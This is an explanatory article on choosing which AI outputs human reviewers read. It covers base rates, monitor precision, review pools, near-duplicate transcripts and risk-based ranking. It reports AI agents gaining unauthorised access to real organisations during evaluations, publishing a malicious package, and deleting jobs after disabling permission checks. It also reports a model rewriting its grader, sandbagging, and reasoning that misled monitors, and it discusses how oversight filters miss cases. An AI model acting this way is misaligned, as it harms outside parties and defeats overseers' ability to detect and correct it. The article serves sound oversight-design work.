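# Choosing which model outputs human overseers should review

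## Why people read only a small share of model outputs

Human oversight of an AI system usually means that people read part of what the system has written or done. A large deployment produces far more than any staff can read, often millions of outputs a week, so someone must choose which outputs they see. Factories face a similar choice when they pick a few parts to inspect, as do tax offices when they pick returns to audit. But with AI models, the bad cases can be far rarer, and the model may be able to influence which of its outputs people inspect.

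Reviewers read transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one piece of model work, including the prompts, the model's actions and replies, and its reasoning where available. Before a person opens a transcript, a monitor has usually checked it. A monitor is an automated system, most often another language model, that scores transcripts or flags suspicious ones. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the common arrangement for agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands and editing files. Monitors raise flags, and human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is a real concern and decide how to respond. Companies do this offline, meaning after the agent has acted, so even a perfect choice of transcripts comes too late to prevent the first harm, though it can limit the damage and stop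 a repeat.

### How much reaches a reader at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company monitors its employees' use of its coding agent, Claude Code. A monitor built on the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model checks a sample of the agent's code edits and commands and raises on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A second model filters out the common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool, also built on a Claude model, condenses the rest. A researcher in AI control (the study of how to use models safely even if they work against their users) then reads the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week, or roughly one transcript for every 500 flags.

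The summaries give the researcher some information about the outputs they don't read. But a summary is itself a model output, and if the summariser omits a revealing detail, the researcher has no reason to look for it.

Half a year later, human review had grown somewhat. In the system covered in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a second automated stage again filters out false positives, and about 50 transcripts a week go to AI control researchers for manual review, according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The pool of monitored outputs was growing too. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

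OpenAI reported in March 2026 that about 1,000 conversations out of tens of millions had gone to people, which is at most about one in 10,000. Its monitor at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the more severe cases went to human review within 30 minutes. The OpenAI and Anthropic ratios aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's compares what people read each week with what the monitor flagged, while OpenAI's compares escalations with the whole pool. In both cases, software makes nearly all the decisions about what a person will see.

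Even employees who only want to follow their own agents don't have time to read all of the output. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, describes a study of Anthropic's workforce that the company published in October. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

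Hiring more reviewers helps only to a degree, because people become less careful when nearly everything they read is harmless. Claude Code usually asks users to approve any command that is not on their allowlist. Anthropic found this check weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious and users stop being careful. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of automated systems erodes the skills overseers need. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but it fits what Anthropic saw among its own engineers. Both are reasons to treat the review budget, the number of outputs or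 hours of reading that reviewers can manage in a period, as small and easy to waste.

### A worked week

Suppose a company's models produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, of which 500 are bad by the company's own standards. A monitor flags 10,000 transcripts, and 400 of those are bad. People can read only 200, which at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, close to one person's work week.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
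|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,900 | 990,000 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Four ratios describe this week:

- The base rate is the share of the pool that is truly bad: 500 in 1,000,000, or 0.05%.
- Recall is the share of the bad transcripts that the monitor flags: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of the flags that are right: 400 of 10,000, or 4%.
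- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags anyway: 9,600 of 999,500, or just under 1%.

A monitor that catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless ones can still be wrong in 96% of its flags, as happens here because harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by about 2,000 to one.

These invented numbers are close to those of a real system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations for misuse right after replying and gives it a priority score for human review. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the invented week, those rates would give 390 true flags and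 nearly 10,000 false ones, a precision of a little under 4%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not reflect harm that both systems miss.

Base rates of misbehaviour vary enormously, and the reviewers' job varies with them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from Transluce, which makes tools for studying agents, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2% of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found agents getting round restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single model responses) and clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002%. These rates differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because a session holds many completions and the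 two groups looked for different things.

A monitor's precision in one pool is a poor guide to its precision in another, because precision depends on the base rate. If the monitor from the invented week kept the same recall and false-positive rate, about 63% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 2%, and a reviewer would find something in most of the transcripts it flagged. At a base rate of two in a million, about one flag in 6,000 would be right, and a reviewer reading 200 flagged transcripts a week would wait more than half a year, on average, for the first true one.

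If reviewers read 200 transcripts a week drawn at random from the whole pool, they find 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1 bad ones on average, and in about nine weeks in ten they find none. If they draw the 200 at random from the flagged transcripts instead, they find 200 × 0.04 = 8 on average, which is eighty times as many.

Those eight are only 1.6% of the bad transcripts. The other 192 readings are false alarms, and 392 bad transcripts that the monitor flagged stay unread. Reading all of one week's flags would take the reviewers 50 weeks. With the flags in perfect order, all 200 readings would be of bad transcripts, so choosing better among the flags could raise the number found each week from 8 to as many as 200. Reordering the flags can't help find the 100 bad transcripts that the monitor missed. Those are among 990,000 unflagged ones, where 200 random readings a week would find about one bad transcript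 a year.

### The selection problem

V is the pool of outputs to select from, and k is the review budget. The task is to choose a set S of at most k outputs from V that maximizes F(S), the benefit of people reading exactly the outputs in S. If the budget is in hours, k limits the total reading time of S instead of the number of outputs.

There are about 10^825 ways to choose 200 transcripts from a million, so nobody can find the best selection by trying them all. Whether there is a faster method depends on the form of F. If F is a sum, each transcript has its own value and the value of a set is the total, so a computer can sort the pool and take the top 200. Sorting can go badly wrong when the value of one transcript depends on which others are in the set. For example, if an agent has made the same mistake in thousands of sessions, the top 200 could all show that mistake.

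To account for copies, a method needs to measure how similar two transcripts are. Methods usually do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a transcript, so that similar transcripts get similar lists. A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two transcripts may well have similar embeddings because they share a topic or a programming language, whether or not they share a fault.

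What F should reward depends on why people are reading, and the three common purposes lead to different selections. For example, suppose a reviewer can read two of three transcripts. A and B are near-copies that are either both bad or both harmless, with a 90% chance that both are bad. C is unlike them and has a 30% chance of being bad.

**Catching particular harms.** Here the reviewer wants to find bad transcripts and act on them by reverting the code, closing the account, or warning whoever was affected. F(S) is the expected number of bad transcripts in S, perhaps weighted by severity. A and B together give 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while A and C give only 1.2, so the reviewer should read both copies, since each may have a separate victim. This purpose suits cases where people already know what they are looking for. When Anthropic looked for further cases of its models reaching real outside systems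 during tests, it could scan for signs of internet access. The first pass over roughly 481 million transcripts still left 9.2 million, which the company gave to Claude to review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

**Discovering unknown failure modes.** A failure mode is a recurring kind of bad behaviour. F(S) is now the expected number of distinct failure modes with at least one example in S. A and B together give only 0.9 because B is a copy of A, while A and C give 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 if C's fault would be a different one. The reviewer should therefore skip B and read C, even though C is probably fine. This kind of reading is very useful to a developer because one good example can be enough to write a new test or retrain a monitor. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other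 methods had not identified, which suggests that a company's existing monitors can miss problems nobody expected.

**Estimating how often failures occur.** The expected share of bad transcripts among the three is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 70%. A reviewer who reads A and B will, on average, estimate 90%, and one who reads A and C will estimate 60%. Only a random choice of pair gives the right estimate on average. This purpose doesn't quite fit the formula, because the value of a set S for estimation depends on how the reviewer drew it, and in particular on knowing each transcript's inclusion probability (its chance of being selected). The same two transcripts can support an estimate if they were drawn at random, but not if they were taken from the top of a ranking.

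Random readings provide direct evidence about the base rate of bad transcripts in the whole pool, even though the 200 in the worked week would find only 0.1 bad transcripts on average. The 200 readings from the flags can show that about 4% of flags are right, but they give no information about the 990,000 transcripts without a flag. Still, 200 random readings provide only a little information about the base rate. They would most likely turn up nothing bad if the pool held 500 bad transcripts, and would still turn up nothing more than a third of the time if it held 5,000.

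## Defining the pool and the unit of review

No selection method can pick an output that isn't in the pool, however bad it is. So before any method runs, someone has to decide which traffic goes in, what counts as one item, and how a computer will compare items. Anthropic's search for security incidents in the summer of 2026 went wrong at this stage, which tends to look like routine setup.

### Which traffic enters

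Anthropic's monitors check some kinds of internal traffic far more heavily than others. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rates from the company's August report in condensed form, and the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists them by type of traffic. In the table, a scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent, and extended thinking is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

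| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Response only | All |
| Responses with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
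| All traffic | Prompt and response | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. Some non-coding use gets no offline monitoring, though Anthropic logs most of it. Thezvi objects to any such exemption and would give every output at least a small chance of being randomly checked.

Checking risky tool calls more often than idle chat makes sense, but a rate of 0.2% excludes nearly all rare events. If one type of traffic contains seven bad runs, and each has a 0.2% chance of entering the pool, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − 0.998⁷, or about 1.4%. At a rate of 25%, it would be 87%.

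According to the security commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all arose on the traffic sampled at 0.2%, but this is unconfirmed. The monitoring passage that thezvi quotes doesn't link the incidents to any sampling rate, and Anthropic gave no such figure in its August post on security. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

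Traffic that no monitor checked can still enter a review pool later if someone kept a record of it. The commentary describes two failures from the August report that differ in whether a record existed. For eleven months, about 133 million exchanges with vendors who supply human feedback ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, and the same setting turned off the logging of classifier flags. Anthropic could still run a new classifier over the transcripts it had retained, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. In the other case, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents with their permission checks off, and staff found out when one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that could confirm this.

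### The search for Anthropic's incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day the reviewers found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information.

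The set of runs was incomplete. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because of the volume and its wish to disclose quickly, and that the search missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker. In July the company had told the public that the earliest incidents dated to April.

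Anthropic only then ran the scan of roughly 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier, which also covered non-cyber evaluations, training environments and subagent logs. The first stage looked for public IP addresses, web addresses and the like, and passed about 2% of the transcripts (9.2 million) to Claude. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

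Better ranking could not have found the fourth incident in July, because it was not in the pool of 141,006 runs. A perfect monitor reading all of them would have reported only three incidents. A reviewer can find a transcript that a monitor ranked too low by reading further down the list, but detecting that a transcript is missing from the list requires comparing the list with an independent record, such as the number of runs in the computing logs. Judging by its account, Anthropic had no such check in July and discovered the gap because an outside party needed the files.

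The size of the pool mattered less than one might expect. The final search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first and found no further incident of that severity. The first search missed an incident because the batch containing it hadn't been collected, even though the batch met that search's definition of runs with possible internet access.

The clean result also depends on the first-stage filter. Web addresses are a sensible clue to intrusions over the internet, but an agent can lie about its test results without leaving one. The result is limited by severity too. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. These don't contradict the September result,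 because Anthropic considers them significantly less severe than the four incidents.

Any filter that runs before human review changes the pool reviewers choose from. In Anthropic's routine monitoring, the second automated stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185. But thezvi points out that in two of the company's tests, it also removed most of the true positives, which reviewers can't recover if they choose only from what remains.

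### Complaints as a pool

A pool made up only of user complaints would probably leave out most failures, although it has the advantage that someone has already noticed a problem. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found 62,557 failures. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the failure was visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

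The 79% overstates the problem somewhat, because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object. In conversations with several turns, which give a fairer figure, 50% of failures were still invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. Failures became much rarer, and most of the rest were again invisible. This last finding is weak evidence about users, because the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers.

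Complaints are also a biased sample of the failures. One common type of failure in the study is a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence and the user accepts. Another is a plausible answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask. Users can't report errors they don't notice, so collecting more complaints would not reveal many of these failures.

With agents, the person harmed may not be the user. After the July search, Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion, so neither could have complained about it. Complaints are worth reading, but they should supplement a pool drawn from the logs.

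### One action, one transcript or several

Reviewers can select single actions, whole transcripts, or groups of transcripts linked by user or task. The choice affects both the base rate of bad behavior and how much of each transcript reviewers see. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain 500 actions each, and ten of the transcripts contain two bad actions each. The base rate is 1% by transcript and 0.004% by action. A monitor that reviews a random 0.2% of single actions will see at least one action from about 86% of 1,000-action transcripts, but an average of only two actions from each.

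A single action is quick to read, but a reviewer often can't tell its purpose from the action alone. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and getting one seemed to require a phone number, so it tried to find money to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider, registered, and uploaded the package, which 15 real systems then ran. A reviewer who saw only the email registration would have had no reason to worry.

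The whole transcript shows the chain of steps, but it can be long, since each incident run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. It also contains the model's own account of what it is doing, which can mislead. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the main incidents. They caught the others but would have missed this one, because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Yet separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool output without the earlier context were much more likely to treat it as evidence of a real system.

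Less context improved judgement there but would worsen it in the email example. A monitor could therefore score the actions and tool outputs twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without, and send people the cases where the scores disagree. Anthropic didn't test this, but its experiment gives a reason to try it.

Some harm is visible only across several transcripts. A cyberattack or a weapons project can consist of requests that each look innocent, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. According to the security commentary, the company caught several attacks made through stolen accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. Linking related transcripts gives reviewers more to read and requires the company to hold data that some customers have asked it not to keep. It also fails when a user spreads the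 work over several accounts. Agent transcripts need linking too, since a parent agent's transcript may show only that it delegated a task, while the damage is in the subagent's log.

### Near-copies and reading time

In four of the six runs that Anthropic found in July, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise and attacked the same company. A selection method that doesn't account for such repeats can make reviewers read about the same failure four times.

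A simple way to find near-copies is to split each transcript into overlapping strings of, say, five words. If A and B are the sets of strings from two transcripts, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of strings they share divided by the number of distinct strings in both. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. A pool of a million transcripts has about 500 billion pairs, so in practice a hashing method such as MinHash first groups the likely matches, and the computer compares only those.

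Merging similar agent transcripts can discard the action a reviewer needs to see. Two transcripts of 10,000 words that differ only in one 20-word command have a similarity of about 0.995, so almost any threshold would merge them, even if the command in one of them wipes a disk. It is safer to remove the standing instructions that all transcripts share, compare the actions, and have the monitor score every transcript before merging. The highest-scoring transcript can then represent its group.

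Each group should also keep all of its outputs. The model recognised that the company was real in all four of the Opus 4.7 runs, but only two of the runs show it reasoning that a real company must be part of the exercise. Someone studying why the model carried on would want to read more than one run. The group's size also matters for estimates, because if groups are drawn at random, a failure that happened 4,000 times is as likely to be selected as one that happened once.

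Transcripts vary even more in reading time than in content. Potts and Sudhof found that a thorough review of a single chat could take extensive research and was often feasible only with AI help. When the review budget is in hours, an obvious rule is to rank transcripts by their chance of being bad divided by their reading time. A five-minute transcript with a 10% chance scores 2% per minute, and an hour-long one with a 60% chance scores 1%. Reading twelve of the short ones also takes an hour, and they include 1.2 bad transcripts on average, twice as many as the long one's 0.6.

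If a team follows this rule strictly, though, people will hardly ever read long runs, which is where the July incidents happened. The team can reserve some review hours for long runs, or have reviewers read only the passages around flagged actions. Reading only those passages takes less time, but it makes the single action the unit of review again.

### Describing transcripts for comparison

A computer can compare transcripts using embeddings of the full text, embeddings of summaries, the sequence of actions, or metadata such as the account, the model version and the tools available.

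Metadata is easy to overlook, but it can group related outputs before anyone reads them. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from evaluations that one outside partner had built, so a field recording who built each evaluation would have grouped them. A field for internet access would have been less useful, because neither company knew that the access was open, and someone would have had to test the connection to find out.

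Text embeddings mostly capture topic, which is often the wrong basis for oversight. Three invented transcripts illustrate this. In A, an agent deletes old database backups, as its user asked. In B, an agent does the same at its user's request, but also turns off the server's audit log (the record of who did what), which nobody asked for. In C, an agent changes the fonts on a web page and also turns off an audit log unasked.

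As a crude stand-in for a topic embedding, count the words "database", "backup" and "font". Say A has 8, 6 and 0, B has 7, 7 and 0, and C has 0, 1 and 9. For the actions, count files read, files deleted and audit logs turned off: 8, 4 and 0 in A, 8, 4 and 1 in B, and 6, 0 and 1 in C. The cosine similarities are:

| Pair | Topic words | Action counts | Actions weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
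| A and B (harmless and harmful) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| B and C (both harmful) | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

When transcripts are compared by topic, the harmful B is close to the harmless A and far from C. Comparing plain action counts barely helps, because routine reading and deleting outnumber the one action that matters. The last column counts each kind of action once per transcript and weights it by ln(N/n), where N is the size of the pool and n is the number of transcripts that contain the action. This puts B close to C, because rare actions get more weight. In a pool of a million transcripts, if 800,000 include reading a file, 100,000 include deleting one and 100 include turning off an audit log, the weights are 0.22, 2.3 and 9.2.

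The improvement depends on someone having put audit logs on the list of actions, so features of this kind work best for failures that people have already thought of. They also don't show whether the user permitted an action. Turning off a log is fine if the user asked for it, and a monitor has to read the request to check. These features may also fail against a model that knows which actions the monitor counts.

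How transcripts should be described depends on what the selection is for. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing a small set of test tasks to represent a full benchmark. Before embedding the agents' transcripts, the method removes terms that identify the code repository, so that similarity reflects what the agent did. That step also works well for oversight. The method also removes words that reveal the result, such as "tests passed". A reviewer looking for agents that misrepresent their work should keep those words, since "tests passed" in a transcript with no test command is a mismatch worth reading.

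Short descriptions can make automated judgements look more reliable than they are. Potts and Sudhof had AI models tag each conversation with 63 possible signals, such as the user expressing frustration or the AI acknowledging a correction. Two AI annotators then judged whether, and how visibly, the conversation had failed. The annotators agreed in 94% of cases when they saw only a report of the signals and in 86% when they read the transcript. But two annotators with the same short report have less to disagree about, and if the signals leave out a failure, both will probably miss it.

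## Ranking outputs by risk or by uncertainty

The simplest way to choose transcripts from a pool is to have a monitor score each one, sort the list and read from the top. The two common scores are risk and uncertainty. A risk score estimates how likely a transcript is to be bad, so reviewers who sort by it read the most suspicious cases first. Uncertainty sampling starts with the transcripts whose labels are least certain under the monitor, because a person's verdict adds the most information there. Under both rules, the value of reviewing a transcript doesn't depend on which others are reviewed, so sorting is enough to make the selection.

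### From a score to a reading list

Risk ranking takes four steps: score the transcripts, calibrate the scores, sort, and cut the list at the review budget.

A monitor can answer yes or no, or it can score outputs on a scale. *All Monitoring Papers*, by the AI safety evaluation organisation Apollo Research, uses severity grades from 1 to 10. Yes-or-no answers can't rank the flagged outputs, so in the worked week all 10,000 flags would tie and reviewers would have to pick their 200 at random. Scales can produce ties too. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for detectors of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a high score on a task instead of doing the task. The stronger detectors on this benchmark gave harmless transcripts scores near 0 and hacks scores near 100. That separates the two groups well, but if thousands of transcripts score near 100, their order means little.

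A severity grade also combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. A grade of 5 could mean a likely nuisance or a less likely disaster, so a team that wants to weigh harm and likelihood separately should ask the monitor to score each one.

Better scores cost more. For broad coverage, Apollo Research suggests combining monitors from three model families. The best trio costs $0.89 per grade, and a cheaper one costs $0.34. Grading all 1,000,000 transcripts of the worked week would therefore cost at least $340,000, while regrading only the 10,000 flags would cost between $3,400 and $8,900. It therefore makes sense to run a cheap monitor on the whole pool and an expensive one on the transcripts it flags.

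Calibration turns scores into probabilities. A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, one in ten of the transcripts it scores at 0.1 is bad. To calibrate it, a team can have people label a sample at each score level, then replace each score with the share of bad transcripts they find there. The sample should come from the pool, because the probability that a score corresponds to depends on the base rate. Suppose half the transcripts in a test set are bad, and a score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1. In the worked week, the base rate is 1 bad transcript to 1,999 harmless ones, so the same score means odds of 9 to 1,999, or a chance of about 0.45%. Even this adjusted figure assumes bad transcripts look the same in the test set as in the pool.

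A team that sorts by a single monitor's score doesn't need to calibrate it. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that the team will select the same transcripts after any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order. Calibration matters when the team merges lists from different monitors or multiplies the scores by another quantity, such as severity.

A team can review every transcript that scores above a fixed threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring transcripts. With a threshold, the queue grows with traffic until reviewers can't finish it. A fixed number keeps the workload steady, but in a busy week reviewers skip transcripts that they would have read in a quiet one. A team can watch for this by recording the lowest score among the transcripts it reads each week. If that score keeps rising, reviewers are leaving riskier transcripts unread.

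Reviewing the highest-ranked outputs first can work well. In an Anthropic test of its own pre-deployment audit, the automated auditing agent alone found only one of three saboteur models. The evidence that led to the other two came from a human auditor, who read some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The aim was to judge whole models, so a few convincing transcripts were enough, and false alarms among the rest probably did little harm.

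### Why most flags are false alarms

In the worked week, only 4% of the monitor's flags are right. A short formula shows where that figure comes from:

odds that a flag is right = odds that any transcript is bad × (recall / false-positive rate)

Here that is 1/1,999 × 0.8/0.0096, or about 1 to 24. The monitor multiplies the odds by 83, but from a very low start.

The formula also shows that lowering the false-positive rate would improve precision more than raising recall. Perfect recall would be valuable because it would add the 100 missed bad transcripts to the queue, but it would raise precision only from 4% to 5%, so reviewers would notice little difference. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to nearly 8%. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless transcript in 2,500.

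A flag from a weak detector barely changes the odds of sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors spent 90 minutes on each record of a research project and then estimated the probability that it contained sabotage. The median estimate was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for benign ones. Flagging every record at 54% or above would catch 51% of the sabotage at a false-positive rate of 31%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Lowering the threshold to 30% would catch 82%, but the false-positive rate would rise to 73%. If 1% of real projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the flags at the higher threshold would be right, compared with 1% if projects were picked at random.

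#### The study behind the 98% figure

In November 2026, the technology news site OpenTools reported in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* that AI models catch about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs but would overwhelm human reviewers at scale. The underlying study is almost certainly *How reliably can AI audit AI?* by Hall and Thompson (2026), an October post that repeats and extends an earlier METR experiment.

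METR (2025) built a dataset called MALT to test its monitors. It holds 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 benign and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. The dataset includes 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking. It also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR found no natural cases of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model edit mentions of the instruction out of the reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 5%, METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts.

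Hall and Thompson used a prompt close to METR's original and tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, from METR's experiment, along with newer auditors including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught OpenAI's o3 rewriting the function that graded its work so that it always passed. OpenTools attributes the 98% figure to GPT-5, puts detection of sandbagging at 71% to 81%, and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

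By the standards of the worked week, that ratio is excellent. It means that 40% of flags are right, ten times the share in the worked week. The reason must be a high base rate, since a monitor that catches 98% of bad transcripts at a 5% false-positive rate would reach that ratio only if about 3.3% of the transcripts were bad. The same monitor does much worse in other pools:

| Base rate | Share of flags that are right | False alarms per real catch |
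|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 29% | 2.5 |
| 0.05% | 1% | 102 |

The middle row is roughly the rate at which Zhang found each of two severe behaviours in real coding sessions. The last row is the week in the worked example, when the monitor would raise about 50,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors can't feasibly catch nearly every case but look extremely useful for assessing how common a behaviour is.

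The 98% is probably optimistic too. METR found its natural reward hacks by looking for anomalous scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating", and having models help classify transcripts. A hack that left none of these traces is unlikely to be in MALT, so missing it does not lower a monitor's score. METR also describes many of its prompted examples as obvious, and considers good results on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

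Results can be much worse when the evidence lies outside the transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged 40 agent transcripts from the task description, the agent's record and the outcome, without machine logs or information about how the grader worked. It missed 65% of the reward hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, so an unflagged transcript was more likely to be a hack than a flagged one. The sample is small, but it shows how much the 98% could depend on hacks being visible in what the agent wrote.

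#### Reducing false alarms

Many false alarms come from agents that fail without cheating. An agent that can't solve a task and submits something broken may leave a record much like that of one that cheats. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that more capable monitors are better at telling the two apart. It measured capability by whether the monitoring model could do the task itself. A Gemini model succeeded in nine of ten attempts, a model with 8 billion parameters in two, and one with 3 billion in none. A monitor that can't do a task may have trouble telling whether an agent failed at it or cheated.

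Training can help too, if it includes harmless cases. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including targets with nothing to find. Including those targets proved necessary to keep false positives low. Their auditors question a model instead of reading logs, but any monitor rewarded only for catches carries the same risk.

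### Review value

A high risk score doesn't always make a transcript the best use of a reviewer's time. The problem may be trivial or slow to check, or nobody may be able to do anything about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these considerations in one formula:

review value = (risk × affordance × severity) / cost

Affordance is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how readily someone can fix the problem. Park and colleagues calculate it by multiplying a number for how explicitly the evidence shows what needs fixing by another for how clear and close to unique the fix is. Cost is the reviewer's time or another measure of effort.

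Suppose answer A probably overstates the scope of a scientific finding, and answer B may contain a wrong figure from a table. The affordance and severity values for these kinds of error come from Park and colleagues, but the risks and times are invented.

| | Risk | Affordance | Severity | Minutes | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overstated scope | 0.9 | 0.09 | 2 | 10 | 0.016 |
| B: wrong figure | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 5 | 0.100 |

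A is more likely to be wrong than B, and an error in A would matter more, so a reviewer who sorts by risk reads A first. But reviewing B is worth six times as much per minute, so a reviewer who sorts by review value starts with B.

The formula needs better inputs than plain risk ranking does, because the risk has to be calibrated and a severity of 2 has to mean twice the harm of a severity of 1. Sorting by value per minute is also only a shortcut when review times differ. If reviewers have an hour, a ten-minute transcript with a value of 10 ranks above an hour-long one with a value of 55, but reading it first leaves too little time for the other. Finding the best selection is then a knapsack problem, which means choosing the items that give the most total value within a fixed limit. When each transcript takes only a small part of the available time, the shortcut loses little value.

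Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers built from two public datasets, one of financial questions and one of scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong in one of five controlled ways. The test allowed review of only 20% of the answers, or 144, so even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unreviewed.

| Queue | Wrong answers left unread | Wrong answers left after repair |
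|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Risk only | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

Nearly every answer reviewers read from the risk queue and the review-value queue was wrong, so there was almost no room for improvement in the first column. The second column counts a wrong answer as fixed only if reviewers read it and the benchmark's rules allow a definite correction. On average, the risk queue contained about 43 such answers and the review-value queue about 102.

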